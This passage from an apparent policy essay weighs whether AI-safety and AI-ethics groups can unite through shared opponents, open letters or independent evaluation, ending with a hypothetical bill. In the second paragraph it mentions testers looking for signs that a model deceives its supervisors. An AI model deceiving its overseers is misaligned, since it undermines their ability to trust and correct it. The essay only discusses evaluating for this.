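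The small number of shared signers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the letters drew signers from different groups. Only employees of leading AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and most of the MAP-AI signers are academics or work in civil society outside the West, so almost nobody could have signed both. The two letters on evaluation make a fairer comparison, since both were open to academics and civil society and came out within weeks of each other. If those two had few signers in common, Pielemeier's worry about coordination would be well founded.

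Demands for independent evaluation are nonetheless the most likely common ground. Testers with inside access to a company can look for both discrimination and signs that a model deceives its supervisors, and both communities need the same access, legal protection and freedom to publish. They can make these demands together before agreeing on which tests matter most. Demands for a pause in development or a ban on one use of AI don't allow this kind of compromise.

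### A shared opponent or a shared research agenda?

Opposition to the large AI companies drew dozens of groups to the declaration and the coalition within about six months. Endorsing a text requires very little of an organization. Members only have to agree that a few companies have too much power, which many people in both communities already believed, and they can still disagree about how likely extinction is.

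But a shared opponent does not seem to be enough to unite the two communities. AI Now and DAIR were not among the declaration's first endorsers, although few institutes have criticized the companies for longer. Their absence suggests that they still distrust some of the other members or were not part of the organizers' circle. Opposing the companies also divides the safety community, because many of its researchers work for them. More than a thousand company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and they would not fit comfortably in a movement against "Big AI". Such a movement also does not suit MAP-AI, because the Global Network Initiative, which runs it, has companies among its members.

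A shared research agenda attracts people more slowly than a common opponent does, but it can include both safety researchers from companies and critics of companies. The association has members of both groups, such as Dragan and Crawford, and can publish work from both. It has also kept Mitchell involved beyond a single talk. Common work therefore seems to unite researchers better, while a common opponent probably works better for unions, churches and campaigners. The evidence for both conclusions is thin because none of these groups has been together for long.

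| Forum | Start | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | November 2024 | Two years, with two conferences |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | Nine months |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | September 2026 | Less than three months |
| MAP-AI letter | October 2026 | Two months |

Two older forums, the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute's conferences, took longer than this to change, and both would have looked like successes at two years old. Access Now left the Partnership more than three years after the Partnership first admitted rights groups, and the conferences became more mixed before they narrowed in their fourth year.

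The political groups may face a harder test sooner, when a legislature makes them choose between their members' priorities. Suppose the US Congress considered a bill that required strict safety tests for the most powerful models but canceled state laws against algorithmic discrimination in exchange. An organization that mainly fears extinction might accept the bargain. A union whose members apply for jobs through those algorithms almost certainly would not. Neither could decide whether to support the bill from the principle of "keeping humans in charge" alone.
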